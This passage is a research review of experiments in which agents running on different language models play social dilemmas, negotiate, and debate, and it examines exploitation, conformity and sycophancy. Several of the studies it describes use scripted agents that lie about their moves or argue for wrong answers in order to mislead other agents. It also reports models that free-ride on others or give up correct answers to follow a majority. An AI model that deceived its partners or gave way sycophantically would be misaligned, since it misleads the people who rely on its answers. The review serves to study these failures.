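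*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested how agents respond to a persistent liar. Four agents, each on a different model, played five rounds of a stag hunt. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10. An agent that hunted hare always earned 3, and one that hunted stag earned nothing if any other agent hunted hare. Before choosing, all four broadcast one word at the same time. One agent, picked at random for each trial, was scripted to always broadcast "stag" and then hunt hare.

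The other agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, after seeing the lie. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for good after the first betrayal in every trial, while Llama-3.3-70B did so in only 3 of 13 trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 2 of 15. Llama and Qwen averaged 0.45 a round, compared with 2.42 for Mixtral and DeepSeek. Llama and Qwen's losses aren't exploitation, because an agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so nobody gained from them.

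Llama's persistence after repeated lies looks more like a habit than a reasonable belief in announcements, though it could also have believed each new "stag" regardless of the last one. El Mir and colleagues analysed the agents' written reasoning and found that the persistent models mentioned betrayal in only 16–21% of cases, compared with 88–92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o's behaviour varied with group size. It switched permanently in every four-player trial but in only 5 of 16 six-player trials.

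Their results also suggest that agents' play depends on how the prompt describes communication. In groups without a scripted liar, each agent saw messages from only two of its three partners. All four hunted stag together in 5% of rounds when the prompt included this fact, and in every round when it didn't. The prompt without it also left out the number of players, so the disclosure may not explain the whole difference.

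El Mir and colleagues cite an earlier stag hunt in which adding a one-word message raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. That result can't be used to predict what removing announcements would do in the Diner's Dilemma, because talk should help in a stag hunt, where everybody wants the same outcome.

No published experiment appears to have removed the announcements from the Diner's Dilemma or explicitly told its agents that announcements aren't binding. Shi and colleagues come close to telling them this in their prompts by calling the final choice private and asking for the agent's "ACTUAL action". They leave it to future work to test explicit instructions about what announcements mean.

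### A test that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would put one Llama agent with four scripted diners that always order expensive, and vary only the announcements and the rules. The table shows how often Llama should order cheap under each explanation.

| What Llama hears or reads | It trusts promises | It has a habit | It misses the dominant strategy | It cares about the others |
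|---|---|---|---|---|
| The others promise cheap | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| The others announce expensive | Rarely | Often | Often | Often |
| Nobody announces anything | Rarely | Often | Often | Often |
| The others promise cheap, but the rules state that promises don't bind | Rarely | Often | Often | Often |
| The others announce expensive, and the rules state that expensive always pays 3.80 more | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Often |
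| The others announce expensive, and an outside company pays their shares of the bill | Rarely | Often | Often | Rarely |

In the last condition, Llama still pays a fifth of the bill, so its own incentives are the same, but ordering the cheap dish no longer saves the other diners money. Repeating the conditions with neutral dish names would show whether the words "cheap" and "expensive" trigger the habit.

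First-round orders would give the cleanest comparison, because Llama would not yet have seen any results. Later rounds would show whether and how quickly it stops ordering cheap as its losses grow. More than one explanation may be partly right. For example, if Llama orders cheap 60% of the time when nobody announces anything and 80% of the time after promises, false promises would account for only the additional 20 percentage points.

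Only the Llama agent would need a language model, so 100 ten-round trials of all six conditions would take 24,000 calls and cost about $5 at the original study's prices. Shi and colleagues could start by checking their existing records to see whether lone Llama agents ordered cheap more often in the first round when more of their partners had promised to.

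## Other experiments in which different models share payoffs or bargain

Shi and colleagues' Llama agents lost money to agents running on other models in a game where everybody announced a move before making it. Other researchers have found similar losses in games without announcements, so a model can be exploited even when it has no promises to misread. But none of these other researchers tested Llama 4 Maverick, and few of their experiments isolate the effect of being outnumbered.

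### Six models in one-shot dilemmas

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). They ran every match-up, including each model against itself, three times in each of four social dilemmas. They prompted every agent to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral labels, so a word like "cheap" couldn't have influenced the choice.

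One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 2 each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. When the models played the game once, the newer ones nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and averaged 0.72, while the others averaged between 1.06 and 1.28.

An agent that cooperates half the time earns an average of 1.50 against a copy of itself but only 0.50 against an agent that always defects. The defector averages 2.00, twice what it earns against another defector. GPT-4o was therefore exploited in the same sense as Llama, although neither model is in the minority in a pair.

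In the three-player public goods game, each player starts with 1 point and either keeps it or puts it into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. A contributor gets half a point back and gives half a point to each of the other two. GPT-4o contributed about 20% of the time and averaged 0.93 points, compared with 1.03 to 1.04 for the others.

These averages cover every mix of models, but they would be almost exactly the same if each model contributed at a fixed rate regardless of its partners. If GPT-4o contributed a fifth of the time in every group and the other models never contributed, GPT-4o would average 0.93 and the others 1.03. A GPT-4o agent would then earn 0.90 as the only one in its group, 1.00 with one other GPT-4o agent and 1.10 with two. It would earn less when outnumbered only because fewer of its partners would contribute.

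GPT-4o's written reasoning shows little sign of trust or generosity. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons agents gave for their actions. Many of GPT-4o's reasons concerned uncertainty about the other players or the value of trying different actions. Sometimes it recognized that one action was dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". If the written reasons are accurate, a model can be exploited just because it fails to act on its own analysis.

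### Four ways to sustain cooperation

The main purpose of the experiment was to compare rules that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents.

Under repetition, the same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. They are told that each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Against a partner with a trigger strategy, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 once and loses 1 in each of the four expected later rounds. To reduce the role of luck, Tewolde and colleagues always ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight.

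Under the reputation rule, agents get new random partners after each round and see those partners' recent records. Agents can then punish a new partner for how it treated others. But an agent that defects to punish a free-rider has the same record as a free-rider. A second version of the rule also shows how each new partner's previous partners had behaved, which should help agents distinguish punishers from free-riders.

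Mediation lets agents delegate their decisions to a third party that follows a public rule. Each agent proposes a rule, they vote, and each then decides whether to delegate under the winning rule. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is for the mediator to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of the one who delegates if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself.

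Contracts change the payoffs by adding payments that depend on what each player does. Agents propose contracts, vote on them, and play under the winning one if everybody accepts it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require a defector to pay 2 to a cooperator. Cooperating would then earn 2 whatever the other player did, and defecting would earn 1.

Each of these rules can in theory sustain full cooperation among selfish agents, but their results differed widely. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7% with no such rule, 59% with repetition, 70% with mediation and 80% with contracts. With reputation they averaged only 32%, or 23% in the version with more information.

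### How the rules change who loses

The table gives each model's average payoff in the three-player public goods game. Everyone earns 1.00 if nobody contributes and 1.50 if everybody does.

| Rule | Claude | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Repetition | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
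| Reputation | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Reputation with more information | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Mediation | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Contracts | 0.85 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.50 | 1.26 | 1.78 |

GPT-4o's disadvantage almost disappeared when agents played repeatedly with the same partners. When partners changed every round, the two Gemini versions earned the least. Tewolde and colleagues observed heavy free-riding in the first round from all models except these two, which probably explains their low earnings. New partners seldom repaid a generous first move, as a partner who stayed could. A good reputation helped little, because agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

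The ranking under reputation may not be stable. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini without reasoning earned the least of the six models with an 80% chance of another round and the most with a 70% chance.

They conclude that cooperation based on repetition deteriorates drastically when co-players vary, meaning that agents meet new partners. Different models played together under both rules, so the drop from 59% to 32% doesn't measure the effect of mixing models. The drop does suggest that repeatedly meeting the same partners, as the purchasing agents with their monthly bill do, gives an agent protection it wouldn't have when trading with strangers.

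Contracts produced the most cooperation and the largest differences between models. Claude averaged 0.85 in the public goods game, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen and both Gemini versions averaged more than the 1.50 that full cooperation pays, which is possible only if they received payments from other agents or kept their own points while others contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its average varied greatly between the three repetitions (reported uncertainty ±0.62), so the size of the loss is doubtful, but a rule that raises the total payoff can still expose one model to new losses.

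Users might abandon models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. Without any of the four rules, the more cooperative models disappeared and everyone's payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population moved towards almost full cooperation. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell from second-highest earner to second-lowest as the mix of models changed. A model's success against a varied group may therefore depend on having partners it can exploit.

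### Reasoning and non-reasoning models in one group

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, directly varied how many agents in a group ran on each model. They formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, in every mix from all GPT-4o to all o1, and ran each mix 100 times. Each group played a ten-round public goods game. The game doubled all contributions and divided them equally, so each agent got back half of its own contribution. The agents made no announcements and didn't know how many rounds there would be.

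In evenly split groups, GPT-4o contributed 95% of the time at the start and o1 contributed 20%. The payoffs below are calculated from these rates for a first round in which each agent has 1 point.

| Group | Each GPT-4o agent | Each o1 agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 1.95 | – |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 1.58 | 2.33 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 0.83 | 1.58 |
| 4 o1 | – | 1.20 |

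As with the shared bill, the gap between the two models is the same in every mixed group, here 0.75, but each additional o1 partner lowers a GPT-4o agent's payoff by another 0.375.

Over ten rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1, and its contributions fell more steeply in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed more than they had at first, so the two models' behavior converged. In evenly split groups, contributions ended below 50%.

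Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups. They also found that groups earned less the more o1 agents they had, so the averages of mixed groups fell between these two figures. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o agents therefore earned less in mixed groups than in groups of their own, while o1 agents earned more, so this was exploitation. It happened whichever model was outnumbered, as with Llama and its opponents in the Diner's Dilemma.

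It is less clear that reasoning decides who gains. Li and Shirado also tested models alone in a one-shot public goods game, 100 times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking contributed 93 times, while DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a non-reasoning model, contributed 23 times. In the more recent *CoopEval* experiments, Gemini without reasoning and Qwen free-rode as consistently as the reasoning models. A model's tendency to contribute is a better predictor of whether it will be exploited than whether it is labeled a reasoning model.

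That tendency can also change within one model. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in the one-shot game when it answered directly and 33% of the time when prompted to work through 15 steps first. So if two companies use the same model but prompt it differently, one could earn a higher payoff than the other.

### Sharing a lake that can recover

In Public Goods and the Diner's Dilemma, an agent can always gain at once by being selfish. With a renewable resource, an agent that takes too much also destroys its own future income. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of this problem. Five agents fish in a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everybody took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The game lasts 12 months, or until less than 5 tons remain and the lake collapses. The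 group can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake, so each agent can earn up to 120 tons over the year.

van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning outperformed general-purpose models of similar size in this simulation. Reasoning led o1 to contribute less in the public goods game, but in the simulation restraint is often in an agent's own interest.

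Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) tested mixed groups in a separate replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They combined GPT-4o-mini with either DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4-Turbo and used single-model groups as the baseline. In those baseline groups, GPT-4o-mini overfished and the other two models didn't.

| Group | Months survived | Average catch per agent, in tons |
|---|---|---|
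| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| 5 GPT-4-Turbo | 12.0 | 120.0 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 4 GPT-4-Turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 32.3 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 23.6 |

The lone GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, before anyone could speak, and cut back once the others had proposed a limit. In a published conversation, it agreed to a DeepSeek agent's suggestion of 10 tons each after it had already caught 20. By then the lake was short of fish. If four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 20, the 40 tons left grow to 80, and the group can safely take only 40 the next month. If everyone catches 10 tons from then on, the lake runs out in the fourth month, about when the groups with four GPT-4-Turbo agents collapsed.

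The DeepSeek groups survived because they took less than usual when necessary. The averages don't separate the two models' earnings, but they are close to what they would be if every agent limited its catch to 8 tons after the first month. GPT-4o-mini would then finish with 108 tons and each DeepSeek agent with 98. Compared with single-model groups, GPT-4o-mini would gain 88 tons and each DeepSeek agent would lose about 21. The minority agent would therefore have gained at the majority's expense, the reverse of what happened to a lone Llama in the Diner's Dilemma.

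Most of the majority's loss would also have been avoidable. If the group had taken 6 tons each in the second month, the lake would have recovered to 100 tons, and they could then have returned to 10 tons each and averaged 118 tons for the year.

A lone DeepSeek agent had no chance to negotiate such a recovery, because its four GPT-4o-mini partners took too much in the first month. Its group averaged 23.6 tons, against 119.4 in all-DeepSeek groups. Being outnumbered seriously harmed the DeepSeek agent, but little of its loss could have gone to the GPT-4o-mini agents, because most of the fish it would have caught in an all-DeepSeek group never existed.

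These figures are rough. With three DeepSeek and two GPT-4o-mini agents, for example, the average comes from one run that lasted all 12 months and two that failed after three and four months. Curvo and colleagues showed that a stronger model can change a weaker one's behavior, which was their aim. To measure exploitation, they would need to report each model's catch separately and run many more trials.

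Other researchers avoid mixed groups on purpose. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes GovSim experiments on relationships between agents. Every team runs on one model, because differences in capability might themselves create leadership, deference or exploitation. This makes sense for studying relationships, but it means that many multi-agent game experiments can't show how one model affects another.

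### A mixed group with one score

Mixing models can also harm everyone equally. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), groups of 2 to 17 players tried to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target. The players couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses. After each round, they learned either whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. A game ended when the group hit the target or after 15 rounds.

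When groups of two or three players learned the exact error, mixed-model groups took an average of 13.8 rounds to solve the game. Single-model groups took between 5.0 and 11.3, depending on the model and prompt, and human groups took 4.3. Unsolved games counted as 15 rounds. Larger mixed groups never solved this version. When players learned only the direction of the error, mixed groups did about as well as many single-model groups.

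All players in this game succeed or fail together, so the payoff gap is always zero and exploitation is impossible. The result resembles the lone Claude agent's loss in Weakest Link, which the payoff gap also did not show.

### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

Bargaining over a price is closer to a pure transfer, because if a sale goes ahead either way, each extra dollar the seller gets is a dollar the buyer loses. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) examines the risks of letting agents make such deals for consumers and businesses. One agent acts as the buyer and another as the seller, and they negotiate the price of real consumer products. Since each side has one agent, neither is outnumbered, so a price advantage in such a setting would be evidence of a difference between models but not of how minorities fare.

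The same applies to each sale in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace trial with 69 of the company's employees, who each had a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers and negotiated in a Slack channel without further human involvement.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because the same people offered the same belongings in all four versions, Anthropic could compare the results for the same person or item with each model.

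People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. For items that sold in at least two versions of the experiment, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. If the two effects add up, the same item would cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

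Anthropic also reports that Opus agents sold items to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18 and to other Opus agents for an average of $18.63. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two sets of deals may have involved different items.

The people Haiku represented mostly didn't notice that they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both parties, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked what they had bought and sold in each version without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. If each person had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

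People may still be able to recognize a bad deal. In the market whose trades were carried out, the agents made 186 deals, so each person took part in between five and six on average. At around $2.50 a deal, the price difference would come to about $14 per person, which could easily matter less to them than whether they got an item they liked. A person who sees only their own deal also can't know that another model would have sold the bike for $27 more.

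The trial had no market in which everyone used Haiku, which is one of the baselines needed to identify exploitation. In such a market, gains and losses from price would cancel out, since every dollar a Haiku buyer overpaid would go to a Haiku seller. Haiku users as a group would be worse off than Opus users only if their agents completed fewer worthwhile deals. They might therefore have done better trading among themselves than with Opus users, but the trial didn't test this. It also didn't test a single Haiku agent in a market full of Opus agents, since participants in the mixed markets were split roughly evenly between the two models.

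Project Deal comes closest to real use, but only the trades from one of the all-Opus markets were carried out, so nobody actually got a worse deal because Haiku represented them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a hypothetical world in which agents from different providers trade and share resources, and lists exploitation among the possible results. None of these studies includes records of what each model earned in a deployed mixed-model system, so the size of losses from exploitation outside experiments remains unknown.

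## Conformity and sycophancy when one agent disagrees with the group

Most experiments on opinion minorities have no payoffs, so an outnumbered agent can lose only influence or accuracy. To explain payoff losses with these results, we need to know why an agent yields to the majority and whether the same tendency would change how it plays a game.

### Following a majority when neither answer is better

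De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a choice between two opinions with no reason to prefer either. The opinions were named by arbitrary letters, and half the group started with each. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of its "friends" and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt left out the agent's own previous opinion and didn't ask it to agree with anybody. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, so agents could be in the minority only by opinion.

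Let m be the difference between the shares of the group holding the first and second opinions, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everybody holds the first. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is 1 and 60% of the group holds an opinion, the agent chooses it about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the split. Above 1, the agent exaggerates any small lead, so leads tend to grow. At 3.75, a value that closely matches how quickly GPT-4 Turbo groups reached agreement, an agent sides with a 60% majority 82% of the time.

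The formula also gives the probability that an agent picks the other opinion when everybody else agrees, which is 12% if β is 1, 1.8% if it is 2 and 0.06% if it is 3.75. For larger β, this probability is about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents close to consensus has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. That number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive for full agreement. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

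In 20 simulations with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but didn't reach it in an average of ten turns per agent. For most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that the largest group able to agree in a reasonable time is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. This limit rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

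*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. In its press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo), De Marzo says all the models followed the same mathematical law. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception because it sometimes went slightly against small majorities.

The meaning of the options also affects what the models choose. When De Marzo and colleagues named the opinions "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. A diner choosing between a cheap and an expensive meal has far more reason to prefer one option than an agent choosing between two letters, so we can't use these values of β to predict what the diner will order.

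### Debates between stronger and weaker models

When a question has a right answer, following the majority can make an agent more or less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this with groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The agents first answered separately, then read each other's answers and reasoning and gave updated answers. The majority answer became the group's. All three agents answered at once, which ruled out first-speaker bias.

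The figures below are the percentages of questions that the group answered correctly, first before and then after the debate. Wynn and colleagues used 100 questions per task and repeated the test five times.

| Group | Common sense | MMLU | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
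| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 Mistral, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 Mistral, 2 Llama | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Wynn and colleagues found that debate lowered accuracy in 14 of 18 cases, and that agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. The largest drop came when one Llama agent debated two Mistral agents on MMLU. That group abandoned a correct answer on at least 12 of every 100 questions, which is 30% of those it had right before the debate.

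A weaker agent in the minority can also lower the group's score. Three Llama agents lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points by debating, but two Llamas and a Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2. Two GPT-4o-mini agents lost at most 2.2 points when they debated a Mistral, a loss too small to distinguish from chance given the published standard errors.

The table also shows that a group can score well below its strongest member when weaker models outnumber it. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on MMLU alone, but its group scored 68.0% after debate with two Llamas and 58.8% with two Mistrals. Conformity explains only part of the drop. The groups scored about 65% before the agents had read each other's answers, because the two weaker agents could outvote the stronger one. Debate then raised the score by 3 points with the Llamas and lowered it by 7 with the Mistrals.

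The maths results depend on how the software settled ties. Mistral alone answered 34.2% of the maths questions correctly, so at least one of two Mistral agents could be right on at most 68.4% of them. Yet two Mistral agents and a GPT-4o-mini agent scored 90.2% before debate. On at least a fifth of the questions, the group's correct answer must therefore have come from GPT-4o-mini alone, presumably because all three answers differed and the software settled the tie in GPT-4o-mini's favour. If debate led the two Mistral agents to agree on a wrong answer, the group's score would fall even if GPT-4o-mini never changed its answer.

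### When an outnumbered agent should give way

The MMLU scores allow a rough check on whether the stronger agents should have changed their answers. If each question has four options, a model's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, and the agents err independently, then the option GPT-4o-mini chooses is 14 times as likely to be correct as any particular alternative. The ratio is 3.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Mistral.

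Two Mistrals that agree provide evidence of about 2.4 to 1 for their answer. GPT-4o-mini's own answer is about six times as likely to be right as theirs, and Llama's is 1.6 times as likely, so both should keep their answers. Two Llamas that agree provide evidence of 14 to 1, which is almost exactly as strong as the evidence from GPT-4o-mini's own answer, so GPT-4o-mini is about as likely to be right if it switches to their answer as if it keeps its own.

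But the debate prompt refers only to "other agents" and doesn't give their models or past scores. If a GPT-4o-mini agent assumes that its partners are as accurate as it is, it should adopt any answer that two of them share. An agent can therefore respond reasonably to what it knows and still make its group less accurate. This problem is specific to groups of unequal ability. A simple way to test how much it matters would be to tell the agents how accurate each model usually is.

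The agents could also have judged the quality of each other's reasoning. Wynn and colleagues suspect that the agents failed to do so because companies train models on human ratings, which tends to reward agreement, but they didn't test this hypothesis.

### Opponents that argue for a wrong answer

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a representative agent that read the answers and reasoning of five peers and then decided alone. Between zero and five peers had instructions to argue for a specific wrong answer, while the rest tried to answer correctly. The questions covered social bias, advanced academic subjects and the choice of software tools. Since the peers could not outvote the representative, any drop in its accuracy came from what it had read.

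Ko and colleagues used the same model for all six agents and varied how many of them opposed the representative. Most of the models they tested resisted one or two opponents but did much worse against three. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy began to fall with the first opponent, and Gemma 3 12B's fell below 10% when all five peers opposed it. A reasoning model in the representative's role was similarly vulnerable.

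The drop at three opponents resembles vote counting, but it isn't clearly irrational. If the two honest peers are right, their answers and the representative's own judgment make three views against the opponents' three. The representative isn't warned that anyone is lying, so three matching answers look like independent evidence.

Next, Ko and colleagues changed the model behind the opponents. Stronger opponents generally lowered the representative's accuracy more. Three opponents on Qwen2.5 14B misled a Qwen representative more than three on the 7B version, and GPT-4o was a more effective opponent than GPT-4o mini. On several tasks, though, Qwen2.5 14B lowered a Qwen representative's accuracy more than GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments from the same model family may be more persuasive. If so, agents on a different model could influence the majority less than their ability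 would suggest.

The representative's accuracy also fell when Ko and colleagues lengthened a single opponent's argument for a wrong answer from one sentence to as much as three paragraphs. Longer arguments may contain more apparent evidence, so this doesn't show that length alone caused the drop.

### Facts that the rest of the group lacks

Sometimes the agent that disagrees knows something the others don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this situation, which psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents on the same Claude model choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the worse option, but individual agents hold unique facts that should lead the group to the better one. The agents discuss the options and then vote.

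Groups of four agents running Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups on the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the agents understood the facts but failed to combine them in groups. If all four agents had voted by coin toss, the better option would have received a majority of at least three votes 31% of the time, so most groups on the other models gained little or nothing from their discussions.

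A group can fail because the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it or because the others ignore it. Only the second failure involves conformity by the majority. An experimenter can't tell which occurred from the group's score alone, but could record whether each decisive fact came up in the discussion, or insert the fact into the discussion in half the trials.

Anthropic also tested the opposite mistake, trusting an unreliable source. An agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical of every source would help against liars but hurt in the hidden-profile test. Mythos 5's results suggest that one model can do reasonably well on both tests if it judges each source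 on its merits.

### Separating sycophancy from weak confidence

An agent may change its answer only because it was unsure of it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, measured this uncertainty by asking six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fill a blank in a sentence, 100 times per sentence. They then asked each model to choose between its most frequent word and another word, first alone and then after up to ten invented participants had all chosen the word the model chose less often.

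When a model had used both its favourite word and the participants' word in at least 5% of its own answers, ten participants raised the rate at which it chose their word by 49 percentage points on average. The rise was 30 points for a word that the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word far in meaning. The models thus followed the group mainly when they already found both answers plausible. When both words were among the model's own, Claude Opus 5.5 showed the smallest rise, at 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the largest, at 73. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference.

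An agent may treat the same wrong answer differently depending on who gives it, which confidence can't explain. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. The models abandoned their own judgment for the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. When the prompt described the peers as GPT models and the tested model as a member of another family, the rate fell to 6.9%. Peers from the model's own family raised it to 16.4%, though that increase wasn't statistically significant.

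Arbitrary labels had similar effects. Models assigned to a "blue" group conformed to blue peers in 16.4% of trials and to green peers in 4.2%. Since the colours are unrelated to who is likely to be right, reasonable updating can't explain the difference. Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to unlabelled peers by half, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of the labels.

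Soffer and colleagues then added a peer that gave the right answer. Averaged over three kinds of label, models facing a wrong majority from their own group conformed in 16.7% of trials without this ally and in 21.4% when the ally came from the other group. A lone dissenter identified to the majority as a different model might therefore make the majority more likely to keep a wrong answer. However, all the peers were text written into a prompt, and nobody has shown that real agents in a mixed-model debate respond this way.

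A model may also conform because it recognises the experiment and imitates the expected behaviour. Many of these studies copy Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports almost no conformity in its version when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Naming it made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conform but had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B.

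These results also suggest that conformity can vary within a model family. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found no conformity in Llama 3.1 8B either, although the other five models it tested did conform. Yet Soffer and colleagues measured their highest rate, 40.8%, in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) varies sycophancy directly by giving debaters and judges personas that range from less to more sycophantic. It counts agreement as sycophantic when an agent puts harmony ahead of its task. If the model and questions stay the same, a difference in accuracy between personas must come from the instructions or from chance. The comparison can show how much harm agreeableness does, but a model that follows an instruction to be agreeable doesn't necessarily have a trained habit of agreeing.

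The best way to test whether training on human ratings makes a model give way too often would be to compare the same model before and after that training. Both versions would see the same peers and answer questions on which they were equally accurate and confident alone. The prompt would state how often each peer was right, which would determine how much an agent should update. If only the trained version gave way too often, the training would be the likely cause.

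### Stubborn minorities

Agents that follow majorities can also end up following a minority that never changes its opinion. Under the formula for the majority force, if a fixed share of a large group always supports one opinion and everybody else starts with the other, the old consensus collapses once the stubborn share exceeds about 9% for β = 1.5, 16% for β = 2 and 28% for β = 3.75. This calculation assumes that the other agents have no built-in preference for either opinion. A stronger majority force makes the group harder to convert, but it also sustains the new majority if the stubborn agents later leave.

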